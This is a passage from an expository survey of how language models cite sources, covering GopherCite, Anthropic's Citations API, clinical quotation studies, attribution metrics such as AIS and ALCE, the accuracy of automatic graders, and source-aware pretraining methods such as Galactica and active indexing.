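GopherCite abstains by replying "I don't know" when the reward model's score for its best answer is below a threshold. The model itself always produces an answer, so the operator decides how cautious the system should be by setting the threshold. The reward score was a better guide to which questions to decline than the probability the model gave its own answer. On Natural Questions, GopherCite scored above the human figure when it could abstain, but the human answers covered every question.

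### What an exact quotation guarantees

On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative, barely more than Gopher's 21.2% without quotations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

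The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true. Menick and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the requirement to quote a source. Hardly anyone writes a page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the system has nothing to quote for the true answer. It did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because it could quote articles that debunk it.

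WebGPT scored much higher than GopherCite on the same test, at 54%. Its graders had to rate how trustworthy the sources were, while GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned, which may explain some of the difference. The systems also differed in size and in how they searched, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

An exact quotation guarantees that the words are in the source, which rules out invented quotations such as the one a court filing attributed to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. A reader can also find the passage by searching the page. But the words may mean something else in context. If an article says "It would be wrong to conclude that morvatide cut deaths by 12%", a quotation that starts at "morvatide" is exact but reverses the meaning.

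The quoted passage may also be unrepresentative. Menick and colleagues give the example of a convincing study that several others failed to replicate. They suggest having a second model look for quotations against the claim, which would help when the documents contain such evidence.

Even an exact quotation may not be enough to support a claim. GopherCite gives one quotation per answer, but some claims need several passages and an argument that connects them. Other claims can't be supported by any short quotation. For example, to support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to quote the occupations of every president.

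Signé (2026) develops GopherCite's restriction further in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which limits a model to continuous passages from the retrieved documents whenever it quotes. The method produced more answers that were exactly correct but scored worse on measures of fluency. The guarantee applies only to text the model presents as a quotation, so a paraphrase can still be wrong.

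### Quoting from memory

Models can also quote without any documents in their input, because they have learned parts of their training data by heart. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to do this more often, with Wikipedia as the trusted source. They measured quoting with a score that software can compute without human help:

quoting score = 25-character strings in the answer that occur in Wikipedia / all 25-character strings in the answer

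The model wrote several answers to each of 20,000 questions. The researchers paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. They trained the model to favour the higher-scoring answer using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

The average score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on Natural Questions. It also rose from 26.8% to 41.4% on ELI5, which was not part of the training. On TruthfulQA, the share of true answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, although the answers became slightly less informative. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points each.

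For example, when asked who has won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model answered LeBron James with four, "followed closely" by Bill Russell with five. The trained model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and used Wikipedia's wording that he had won "a record six times".

This guarantee is weaker than GopherCite's. Twenty-five characters is about five words, and Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not favour a few long quotations over many short ones, so a false sentence can be made of genuine fragments. If the trained model had put Wikipedia's wording about six awards after LeBron James's name, the answer would have scored almost as well. The software also reports only whether a string occurs in Wikipedia, not which article contains it, so the reader gets no citation to follow.

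### Pointers to the passage

Another way to keep a model from altering a quotation is to have software copy it. In January 2025 Anthropic added the Citations feature to its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its Claude models. According to Anthropic (2025), the software splits the documents a developer supplies into sentences, and Claude refers to those sentences as it writes. The software then turns each reference into a pointer and extracts the passage. The pointer gives the positions of the first and last characters for plain text, and page numbers for PDFs.

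In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes trying the feature on launch day with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an article he had written about language models. Claude wrote that 18 organisations now had models ranked above the original GPT-4. The response pointed to characters 288 to 531 of the article, which contain that figure. A program can use such positions to highlight the passage for the reader.

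Although the pointers give positions in characters, the smallest passage they can mark by default is a sentence. This gives some protection against quoting out of context, because a sentence beginning "It would be wrong to conclude" would be returned whole. A warning in the sentence before the quotation could still be left out.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's developer guide *Citations* says that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer leads to a real passage, but that passage may not support the claim. Some claims may also have no citation. The November 2026 version tells developers who extract data with the feature to check that each value has a citation, because the API does not guarantee one.

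At launch, Anthropic reported that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most systems developers had built themselves, but published little about how it measured this. One customer, the financial software company Endex, said invented sources and formatting errors fell from 10% to zero.

### Exact quotations for clinical claims

By 2026 most leading models could copy text accurately when simply told to. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested how often the copied words were enough to support the claim. It used 222 questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from 74 subsections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Some questions asked for a fact, some described a patient, and some asked how to discuss a treatment.

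Fourteen models received the same retrieved sections for each question. They were instructed to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short exact quotation after every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then used the question, the claim and its quotations to assess whether the quotations supported every point in the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, its judgments matched those of two of the researchers 91% and 89% of the time.

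The table shows eight of the models. The first three columns come from the main experiment, and the last from a repeat with different instructions.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence | Fully supported under the revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
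| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% | 8.3% |

Small models often failed before it mattered whether a quotation supported its claim. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations were not exact. Larger models mostly failed because the claim contained a detail that the quotation left out. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week.

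Some errors could matter more to a patient. In 40 of Opus 5's 401 incompletely supported claims, the main fault was that the claim's recommendation was stronger than the quotation's.

Longer claims are harder to support, and Opus 5 wrote more of them than GPT-5.4, but length does not explain the whole gap. Among claims under 25 words that had an exact quotation, 59% of Opus 5's were fully supported, compared with 81% of GPT-5.4's.

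Most of the missing evidence seems to have been in the sections the models had read. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to find it there, Opus 5's share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The researchers checked that the recovered passages were exact but did not rerun the support test on them, so the real share may be lower.

The scores were also low partly because the instructions asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the quotations became longer and the share of quoted claims with full support rose by 11 points on average. Almost half of Opus 5's claims still lacked full support.

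The exact percentages depend on the run and the judge. Opus 5 scored 43% in both repeats of the original experiment, and a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, gave lower scores to all fourteen models. The conditions were favourable in that every question came from a guideline in the collection. The study did not test whether the advice was medically correct.

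## Measuring whether a source supports a claim, from 2021

The graders for WebGPT and GopherCite followed different instructions, so nobody could compare how often the two systems' sources supported their answers. In 2021 Rashkin and colleagues proposed a common test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A claim passes if an ordinary listener would accept it with "According to this source" in front. Many later measures of support were designed to apply this test with less work.

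### The "according to" test in practice

Raters can only check a complete statement against a source. In a conversation about George Harrison's first album, a chatbot might answer "He was 25 years old", which raters can't check without knowing who "he" is and what time the answer refers to. They therefore judge the answer's explicature, a rewording that has the same meaning but makes sense on its own, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." A sentence *s* in context *c* is attributable to a source P when its explicature, E(c, s), is a clear and complete statement and a hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)".

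Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad to apply the test. Five of them judged each answer, and the majority verdict counted. Each rater first read the answer and any earlier conversation without the source, because raters who can see the source tend to forgive an unclear answer. If the rater could understand all of the answer, they then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the answer. The whole answer failed if a single detail was unsupported, the wording was misleading or important context was missing.

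To check that the test worked, the researchers applied it to T5, a small Google model. 88% of T5's understandable answers passed when it had the relevant document in its input, compared with 25% when it didn't.

Two raters gave the same verdict on 88–92% of the answers, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers also rated 50 examples each from two of the datasets and settled their differences by discussion. Individual raters matched these expert verdicts less often, 78% of the time on conversational answers and 86% on news summaries, and were usually more lenient when they differed. Many of the disputed documents named a person differently from the answer, for example by surname only, so a strict reader could doubt they meant the same person.

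Human rating is slow, with even experienced raters taking an average of 73 seconds over a conversational answer and more than four minutes over a news summary. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark based on AIS. They kept human ratings as the standard but showed that an automatic score correlated with them well enough to be used during development.

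### Recall and precision in ALCE

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) made the scoring fully automatic in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions. Some have short factual answers, some call for a list, and some come from the ELI5 forum. A system must find 100-word passages in Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages, then write an answer in which each sentence cites up to three of them.

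An entailment model, which is a classifier that decides whether one text implies another, takes the place of the human rater. ALCE uses one called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. Let C be the set of passages that a sentence *s* cites, and let φ(C, s) be 1 if the model finds that those passages, joined together, imply *s*, and 0 if not. Then:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, otherwise 0

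A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant, otherwise 0

A sentence has a recall of 1 if its cited passages together imply it. A citation is irrelevant if it does not imply the sentence by itself and the remaining citations together still do. The answer's citation recall is the average recall of its sentences, and its citation precision is the average precision of its citations.

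Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about the fictitious drug morvatide, with six citations to five passages, A to E.

| Sentence | Cites | What the passages say | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morvatide is a treatment for heart failure. | A | A says this | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| In a trial of 4,000 patients, morvatide cut hospital admissions by 12%. | B, C | B gives the size of the trial, C the fall in admissions | 1 | 2 of 2 |
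| Morvatide can cause dizziness and nausea. | D, E | D lists both side effects, E gives the drug's price | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Morvatide cut deaths by 12%. | C | C covers admissions only | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| **Whole answer** | 6 citations | | 3 of 4 = 75% | 4 of 6 = 67% |

Neither B nor C alone implies the sentence about the trial, but removing either would leave that sentence unsupported, so both are precise. E is irrelevant because D is enough without it. If E had also listed both side effects, it would have counted as precise even though the sentence didn't need it. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise this redundancy because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

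In 2023 ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), given five passages per question, scored 73.6% for citation recall and 72.5% for citation precision on ALCE's ambiguous factual questions. On the ELI5 questions its recall was 51.1% and its precision 50.0%, so about half its sentences lacked full support from their citations. GPT-4, also given five passages, had lower recall, at 68.5% on the ambiguous questions and 44.0% on ELI5.

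### What the two scores miss

ALCE has no category for partial support. A sentence with three facts, two of them in the cited passage, scores zero, the same as a sentence that cites an unrelated passage. The precision rule can also penalise a useful citation. If passage E had listed dizziness but not nausea, it would have confirmed half the sentence, but ALCE would still have labelled it irrelevant because passage D covers both. Gao and colleagues had people check the citations, and those people agreed with only 66% of ALCE's "irrelevant" labels.

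This rule can change which model scores higher. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores under both ALCE's metric and a revised version of it. In one setting, Llama 2 7B had higher precision than GPT-3.5, a much larger model, under ALCE's metric (61.6% against 39.5%), but slightly lower precision under the revised one (70.3% against 72.3%). Recall hardly changed between the two versions.

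Other evaluations have added a middle grade. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes an evaluation, supported by the US standards agency NIST, in which assessors choose between full, partial and no support.

Some claims need evidence from more than one page. ALCE joins the passages before testing these claims, which is why the sentence about the trial passes. Many newer evaluations of web research test each claim against one page at a time. Examples include Leung and colleagues' benchmark and the citation score of DeepResearch Bench, a test for research agents. If such an evaluation required each page to support the full claim, B and C would both fail. However, testing joined passages does not show whether they come from independent sources.

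Some sentences don't need a citation. ALCE counts every sentence, on the grounds that almost all of them contain information worth sourcing. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people examine 1,200 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models and found that 13% of the statements did not come from the retrieved passages. Some repeated the question, and others drew a conclusion from earlier sentences, such as the number of calories in an Oreo without its filling. "I cannot find an answer from your documents" also belongs in this group, so ALCE gives zero recall to a model that replies that it has no evidence.

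How a metric treats sentences that need no source can affect the score more than how well the model cites. For example, an answer might have ten sentences, six of which need no source and have none. Of the other four, two are fully supported and two are unsupported. ALCE's recall would be 20%. The metric behind LongCite, a pair of models fine-tuned to cite, gives full credit to sentences that need no source, so the score would be 80%. CiteEval excludes those sentences, so the score would be 50% if each supported sentence scored 1 and each unsupported one 0.

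CiteEval also exempts facts that the model supplied from memory, such as the chemical formula of phenol when the passages give only its molar mass. But a reader may well want a source for the formula, and a model could improve its score by making more claims from memory. Statements from memory made up only 3.1% of the total, so the exemption probably has little effect on CiteEval's own results.

A system can also get a nearly perfect citation score by copying. When Gao and colleagues returned the top search result as the answer, citing itself, it scored 99.4% for both recall and precision. The first two sentences of that result scored 98.7% on their own, but contained less than half as many of the expected answers as ChatGPT's responses did. Copying also does well in human AIS ratings, where a summariser that only copied sentences from news articles passed 99.4% of the time, compared with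 87.2% for one that wrote its own. A high citation score is informative only alongside some measure of whether the answer was useful, so ALCE also reports correctness and fluency.

Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics in the 134 papers they surveyed. Two papers that both report "citation recall" may have measured quite different things.

### CiteEval's case against yes-or-no support

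Xu and colleagues also argue that support should not be the only measure of a citation, however accurately a model can detect it. In their example, a chatbot explains inertia and cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script supports the sentence, so an entailment model gives the citation the top score, even though the retrieved passages include one from a physics book. If no retrieved passage fully supports a sentence, citing the best available one scores zero, even though it would help a reader more than no citation.

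CiteEval therefore takes into account the question, the whole answer and all the retrieved passages, including those the model did not cite. Human raters first proposed edits, such as deleting a misleading citation or adding a more credible one, then graded each sentence's citations from 1 to 5. About 28% of the grades were 2, 3 or 4, intermediate grades that a yes-or-no score cannot express.

Xu and colleagues measured how closely several automatic metrics correlated with these grades, with 1 being a perfect correlation. ALCE's recall, computed with an entailment model, scored 0.41. LongCite's recall, graded by GPT-4o, scored 0.61, and CiteEval's own metric, also based on GPT-4o, scored 0.73.

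These figures do not show that entailment models are bad at detecting support. The raters followed guidelines that reward credibility and penalise redundancy, which ALCE was not designed to measure, and the instructions for CiteEval's metric include those same guidelines. The biggest improvement was between the two recall metrics, and much of it may be due to the stronger grader. The objection about the film script is still a good one, but it concerns source quality, which Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left to other measures.

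### How accurate automatic graders are

Gao and colleagues found that TRUE's verdicts matched those of human raters for 85.1% of the recall judgments and 77.6% of the precision judgments. Language models soon took over much of this grading. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at grading answers from Microsoft's New Bing. New Bing also ran on GPT-4, and the paper warns that a model may be biased when grading its own text.

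*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested graders on a wider range of material. It combined seven datasets of claims, evidence and human verdicts, balancing each so that half the claims were supported. It scored graders by macro-F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported claims. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on some of the data, scored about 80%, but it scored 61% on questions written by experts in their own fields. Random guessing would score about 50%.

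To find out why graders fail, Li and colleagues examined 321 errors made by GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. In 66% of them, the model had missed a detail or failed to make a simple inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man "became a traitor" to his party when the evidence showed only that he had fallen out of favour with the regime. In another 27%, the human raters had read the whole web page, but the model had only an extract.

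The human verdicts can also be hard to assess. Raters accepted the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002, while GPT-3.5 rejected it. The extract said that by 2026, Ireland would not have played in "the finals" since a campaign 24 years earlier. Li and colleagues treat this as a problem with the label because they think the extract doesn't sufficiently support the claim. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the raters seem to have been right, as long as a reader can tell which finals the extract means.

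An automatic scorer that works well on one kind of answer may fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight scorers on four of the AttributionBench datasets. They measured how often a scorer ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A standard entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual claims, the best of the eight, but 0.53 on long answers to ELI5 questions. BERTScore, which only measures how similar two texts are, did best on the long answers, with 0.91.

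The length of the evidence doesn't fully explain the collapse, since the entailment model scored 0.93 on one dataset and 0.60 on another with evidence of similar length. MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against evidence, was steadier, scoring 0.88 on the short claims and 0.85 on the long answers. A prompted language model also avoided the collapse, but it cost about 100 times as much and was not always the best.

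### Judge models against people in 2026

In the newest comparison, a September 2026 study of clinical quotations by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with each of two human annotators about 90% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (91%). *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, also found high agreement between a judge model and an expert, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

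Agreement was lower for research reports that draw on web pages. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims, and a judge model agreed with them on whether the claim was fully supported only 69% of the time. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%. In the clinical study, each claim came with a short quotation, which made the test easier because the judge did not have to search a page for the evidence.

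Leung and colleagues tested eight models as judges of factual support, using a benchmark with many planted errors, and found that none stood out. F1 scores for supported claims ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the margins of error overlapped for all eight. Opus 4.6 cost about 50 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B. Two of the models, including Opus 4.6, had also helped produce the reference labels, which a person then reviewed, so these two models' scores may be slightly inflated.

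A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the annotator used for comparison. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) agreed with one of two annotators on 90–95% of claims and with the other on 80–90%. GPT-5.2 flagged as unsupported 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. The annotators worked on different claims, though, so some of the difference may come from the samples.

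### How a grader's errors bias the score

An accuracy of 90% does not mean that a reported citation score is within ten points of the truth, or that it is too high or too low by any fixed amount. The bias depends on two error rates and on how good the citations are. The false positive rate is the share of unsupported claims that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of supported claims that it rejects. Then:

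reported score = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

*AttributionBench* provides realistic error rates. On claims from commercial AI search engines, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 33.2% of all examples and wrongly rejected 3.5%. Since half the examples were unsupported and half were supported, its false positive rate was about 66% and its false negative rate was 7%. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning first, the rates were 39% and 17%. The table applies these rates to three imaginary systems, and adds a grader whose false positive and false negative rates are both 10%.

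| True share of supported claims | Score from a grader with 10% errors both ways | Score from GPT-4 with reasoning | Score from GPT-4 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 48% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |

The most lenient grader gives the most accurate score for the best system, because that system makes few unsupported claims for it to accept. The grader would therefore seem excellent if tested only on good citations. But it hides most of the difference between systems, shrinking a real gap of 40 points between the second and third to about 10. The grader with a 10% error rate makes the worst system look better than it is and the best one look worse.

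Leung and colleagues point out that F1 does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Their benchmark has 624 pairs of claims and citations, of which about 115, or 18.4%, are supported. A lenient judge that accepted 105 of the supported pairs and 70 of the unsupported ones would have an F1 of about 0.72, and so would a strict judge that accepted 70 supported pairs and 8 unsupported ones. But the lenient judge would pass 28% of the citations, and the strict one 12.5%. Leung and colleagues therefore also report the difference between a judge's pass rate and the true one, which they call pass-rate drift.

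Judges sometimes accept claims they should reject and reject claims they should accept. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the judge and the researchers disagreed on 31% of the claims, and in 85% of those cases the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. The judge's score was therefore about 22 points too high by the researchers' standard.

In the clinical study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was, if anything, too strict. Both annotators agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, but they upgraded four or five of the 30 claims it had called partially supported. If the same pattern held for all of Claude Opus 5's claims, the share rated fully supported would rise from 37.1% by up to eight to ten points, but the sample is too small for a precise correction.

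If the error rates are known, the formula can be reversed to recover the true share:

true share = (reported score − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

For GPT-4 without reasoning, a reported 79.7% is corrected to (0.797 − 0.664) / (1 − 0.07 − 0.664) = 50%. The correction works only if the rates come from human verdicts on the same kind of claims and sources, because Ding and colleagues' results show that a grader's performance can change considerably between datasets. Human verdicts are still needed when there are several judges. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that averaging judges with different thresholds produces another arbitrary threshold, because nothing ties the result to the right answer. For example, if all the judges are lenient, their average will be too.

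The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same, which may not hold once developers use the grader to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the sample of factual questions that people also rated, recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% according to ALCE, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% according to the human raters. The answers improved, but choosing the highest score also favours answers that the grader has overrated, and the gain measured by the raters was little more than half of ALCE's. On the ELI5 questions the gains were closer, at 10.2 points according to ALCE and 8.9 according to the raters.

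## Teaching sources during pretraining, from 2022

A language model can answer correctly from memory without being able to name a source. Documents rarely repeat their own title after each fact, so the model can learn a fact in pretraining without learning where it appeared. Since 2022 a few groups have tried putting sources into the training text so that a model can name the document a remembered fact came from without running a search. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CitePretrain*, call this an internal citation, as opposed to an external citation to a page the system has just fetched.

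### Galactica's reference markers

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 120 billion parameters that Meta trained mostly on scientific papers. Wherever a paper cited another, the researchers wrote the cited work's title and first author's surname between special opening and closing tokens. A sentence about a type of neural network would contain "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" instead of a bracketed number. To get a citation, a user types some text followed by the opening token, and the model writes a title. The researchers also tried alphanumeric codes in place of titles. Titles gave more accurate citations, but the smaller models were more likely to make up titles.

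"Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science" tested the model on three sets of citations and compared it with search software that looked up the same text in an index of papers.

| Task | Smallest Galactica (125 million parameters) | Largest Galactica (120 billion) | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset | 7.0% | 51.9% | 30.9% |
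| Name the paper that introduced a concept from another field | 6.4% | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Fill in a missing reference in a paper outside the training data | 7.1% | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Galactica learned a lot about who cites what. But the search methods it beat were simple and could not rephrase a query, so the result does not show that memory is better than search in general. The accuracy figures also do not separate errors that name a different real paper from errors that invent one.

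Galactica also favoured well-known papers. Taylor and colleagues compared how often predicted and correct references appeared in the training data, and found that the smaller models chose popular papers too often. The bias shrank as the models grew but had not disappeared at 120 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* reports that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 favoured highly cited papers more than human authors did. This is a problem for attribution because the most famous paper on a topic may not contain the claim being cited.

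According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta took down the public demo on 17 November 2022, after three days. Users had been posting articles that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* describes citations that named real authors but linked to papers and code repositories that did not exist. In a statement quoted in the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), Meta called the takedown a pause and kept the models available to researchers. Ross Taylor later wrote, in a comment that Willison reproduces, that his overstretched team of eight had released "a base model without checks".

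Better checks might have caught the worst output, but the training method itself did not restrict Galactica to titles that exist. The special tokens taught it when to write a reference and what one looks like. It also learned which papers other authors cite in similar sentences, but this did not enable it to identify where it had learned a fact itself.

### Identifiers in the training text

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) worked on that second problem. They inserted an identifier into the text of every training document. They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100,000 short lists of facts about invented people. One document, about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston, had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

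The model first continued its next-token training on all the documents, with their identifiers. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents. When asked where Lora Johnston works, for example, it learned to answer "Microsoft Teams" and add the identifier. They tested it on questions about the other half, whose identifiers it had seen only during the next-token training. Software restricted it to existing identifiers, so it could cite the wrong document but not invent one.

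When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could not cite the test documents reliably. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that an identifier at the end teaches the model to predict it from the whole document, whereas a question and its answer supply only one fact. Placing the identifier after every sentence worked much better. With this placement, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those.

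However, repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. As a compromise, the researchers put the identifier once, at the end of each document, and trained the model to answer, recite the rest of the document, and then give the identifier. The identifier then follows the same text as it did when the model learned it. This method harmed the model's English predictions less but made every answer longer.

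The model also needed to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. Copying facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Shuffling the sentences improved both, presumably because the model learned to associate the identifier with each fact rather than with one sequence of sentences.

The model did not depend on guessing identifiers from the names in the questions, which was possible because the identifiers contained parts of surnames. With random eight-digit identifiers, its first choice was still right 39.8% of the time.

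These were easy conditions for citing, because each fact appeared in only one document and followed a fixed sentence pattern. Real documents are longer, overlap with each other and express the same fact in many ways.

### Active indexing

Huang and colleagues tried the same two stages on more realistic material. Their corpus had about 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, scientific papers, Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and RepliQA, a collection of invented documents that were new to the models. They used titles as identifiers because models recalled them better than numbers. In a preliminary test, a small Llama model given the full text of a paper ranked the right title first 53.3% of the time, but the right numerical code only 2.0%. Where titles were missing or duplicated, a language model wrote new ones.

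The basic method, passive indexing, puts the source's title after each stretch of text, and the model has to learn the connection from that alone. Active indexing adds practice questions and answers, written by other language models, that go both from title to content and from content to title.

In source-to-fact practice, the question names a document and the answer gives some of its content. If the corpus had an article called "Morvatide in Heart Failure", the question might be "According to 'Morvatide in Heart Failure', what did the drug reduce?" and the answer "Hospital admissions, by 12%."

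In fact-to-source practice, software collects related passages from two to four documents. A language model then writes a question that draws on several of them and an answer that gives a title after each claim. For example, the answer to "How do newer drugs affect hospital admissions for heart failure?" might state that morvatide cut admissions by 12% and name the article, then do the same for a second drug and a second article.

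The practice material came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original corpus. In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 5,000 questions with cited answers. During testing, software restricted citations to titles in the corpus. The table shows citation precision before and after the switch from passive to active indexing.

| Source of the answers | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
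|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 17.1% → 23.9% | 24.1% → 30.9% | 27.1% → 40.9% |
| Web pages (ELI5 questions) | 7.1% → 19.7% | 8.9% → 29.3% | 9.3% → 33.2% |
| Scientific papers | 1.1% → 20.0% | 2.4% → 32.6% | 2.3% → 34.8% |
| Invented documents | 1.8% → 10.5% | 2.4% → 24.4% | 2.0% → 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues report gains of "up to 30.2%". This is the percentage-point increase for the 7B model on scientific papers, from 2.4% to 32.6%. Despite this large improvement, about two-thirds of that model's citations were still wrong. As a rough comparison, GPT-3.5 with retrieval scored 72.5% on ALCE's ambiguous factual questions, which come from the same dataset as the Wikipedia questions here, although the scoring was not identical.

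The scores for papers and invented documents are somewhat too low, because only the document the question was based on counted as correct. When the researchers checked a 7B model's answers about the invented documents, 7% cited a different document that also supported the answer.

The gain was smallest on Wikipedia, where the 7B model already had 20.0% precision without indexing. The models had probably learned many Wikipedia titles in their original pretraining, and the title is often the name of the person or thing in the question.

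GPT-4.1 answered many more questions correctly than the Qwen models, but its citation precision was 23.0% on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and papers. The comparison puts GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage because the software could not restrict its citations to titles in the corpus, and because GPT-4.1 could not have learned the titles that a language model had made up for some of the web pages.

Active indexing seems to work because remembering a title and using it are different skills. When the 7B model was given the full text of an invented document, extra rounds of passive indexing raised its accuracy at naming the document from 27.0% to 74.6%. But its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.0% when it had only a question and its own answer. With active indexing, its accuracy was 95.2% with the full text and 54.2% with only the question and answer. Paraphrasing the facts without practice at citing them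 helped less than active indexing.

Adding more practice material kept helping, up to 16 times the size of the original text, the most the researchers tried. They measured this trend only on the invented documents, which contain about 9 million tokens, so it may not hold for a corpus of realistic size. The 14B model beat the 7B on all four sets of questions, but Huang and colleagues leave open whether the gains would continue at 100 billion parameters.

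### Plausible titles

A model could score fairly well by choosing whichever title most resembles its answer. To check for this, Huang and colleagues sorted questions about the invented documents by how many other titles resembled the answer more than the correct one did. Precision was 55.9% when the correct title stood out and 40.0% when hundreds of other titles were closer to the answer. The model had therefore learned links between facts and documents, but it also used the wording of titles as a clue.

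That clue sometimes led the model to cite the wrong source. When asked how Boston was addressing the digital divide, it cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounds right but does not support the answer. Other errors are harder to explain. The model gave a good account of why online communities decline as they grow, but cited an article about the far right in Canada for three of its five claims. Because these citations lead to real documents, a reader may have to open them to find the mistake.

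Even a correct internal citation does not prove where the model learned the fact. Khalifa and colleagues argue that such citations should be more faithful than those based on retrieval, because the same parameters hold both the fact and its source. This is plausible for invented documents, since the model could not have learned their contents elsewhere. But Qwen had probably seen many of the Wikipedia facts, perhaps on other websites, before Huang and colleagues began training it, so it could have learned to attach Wikipedia titles to facts it already knew.

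### Memory compared with search

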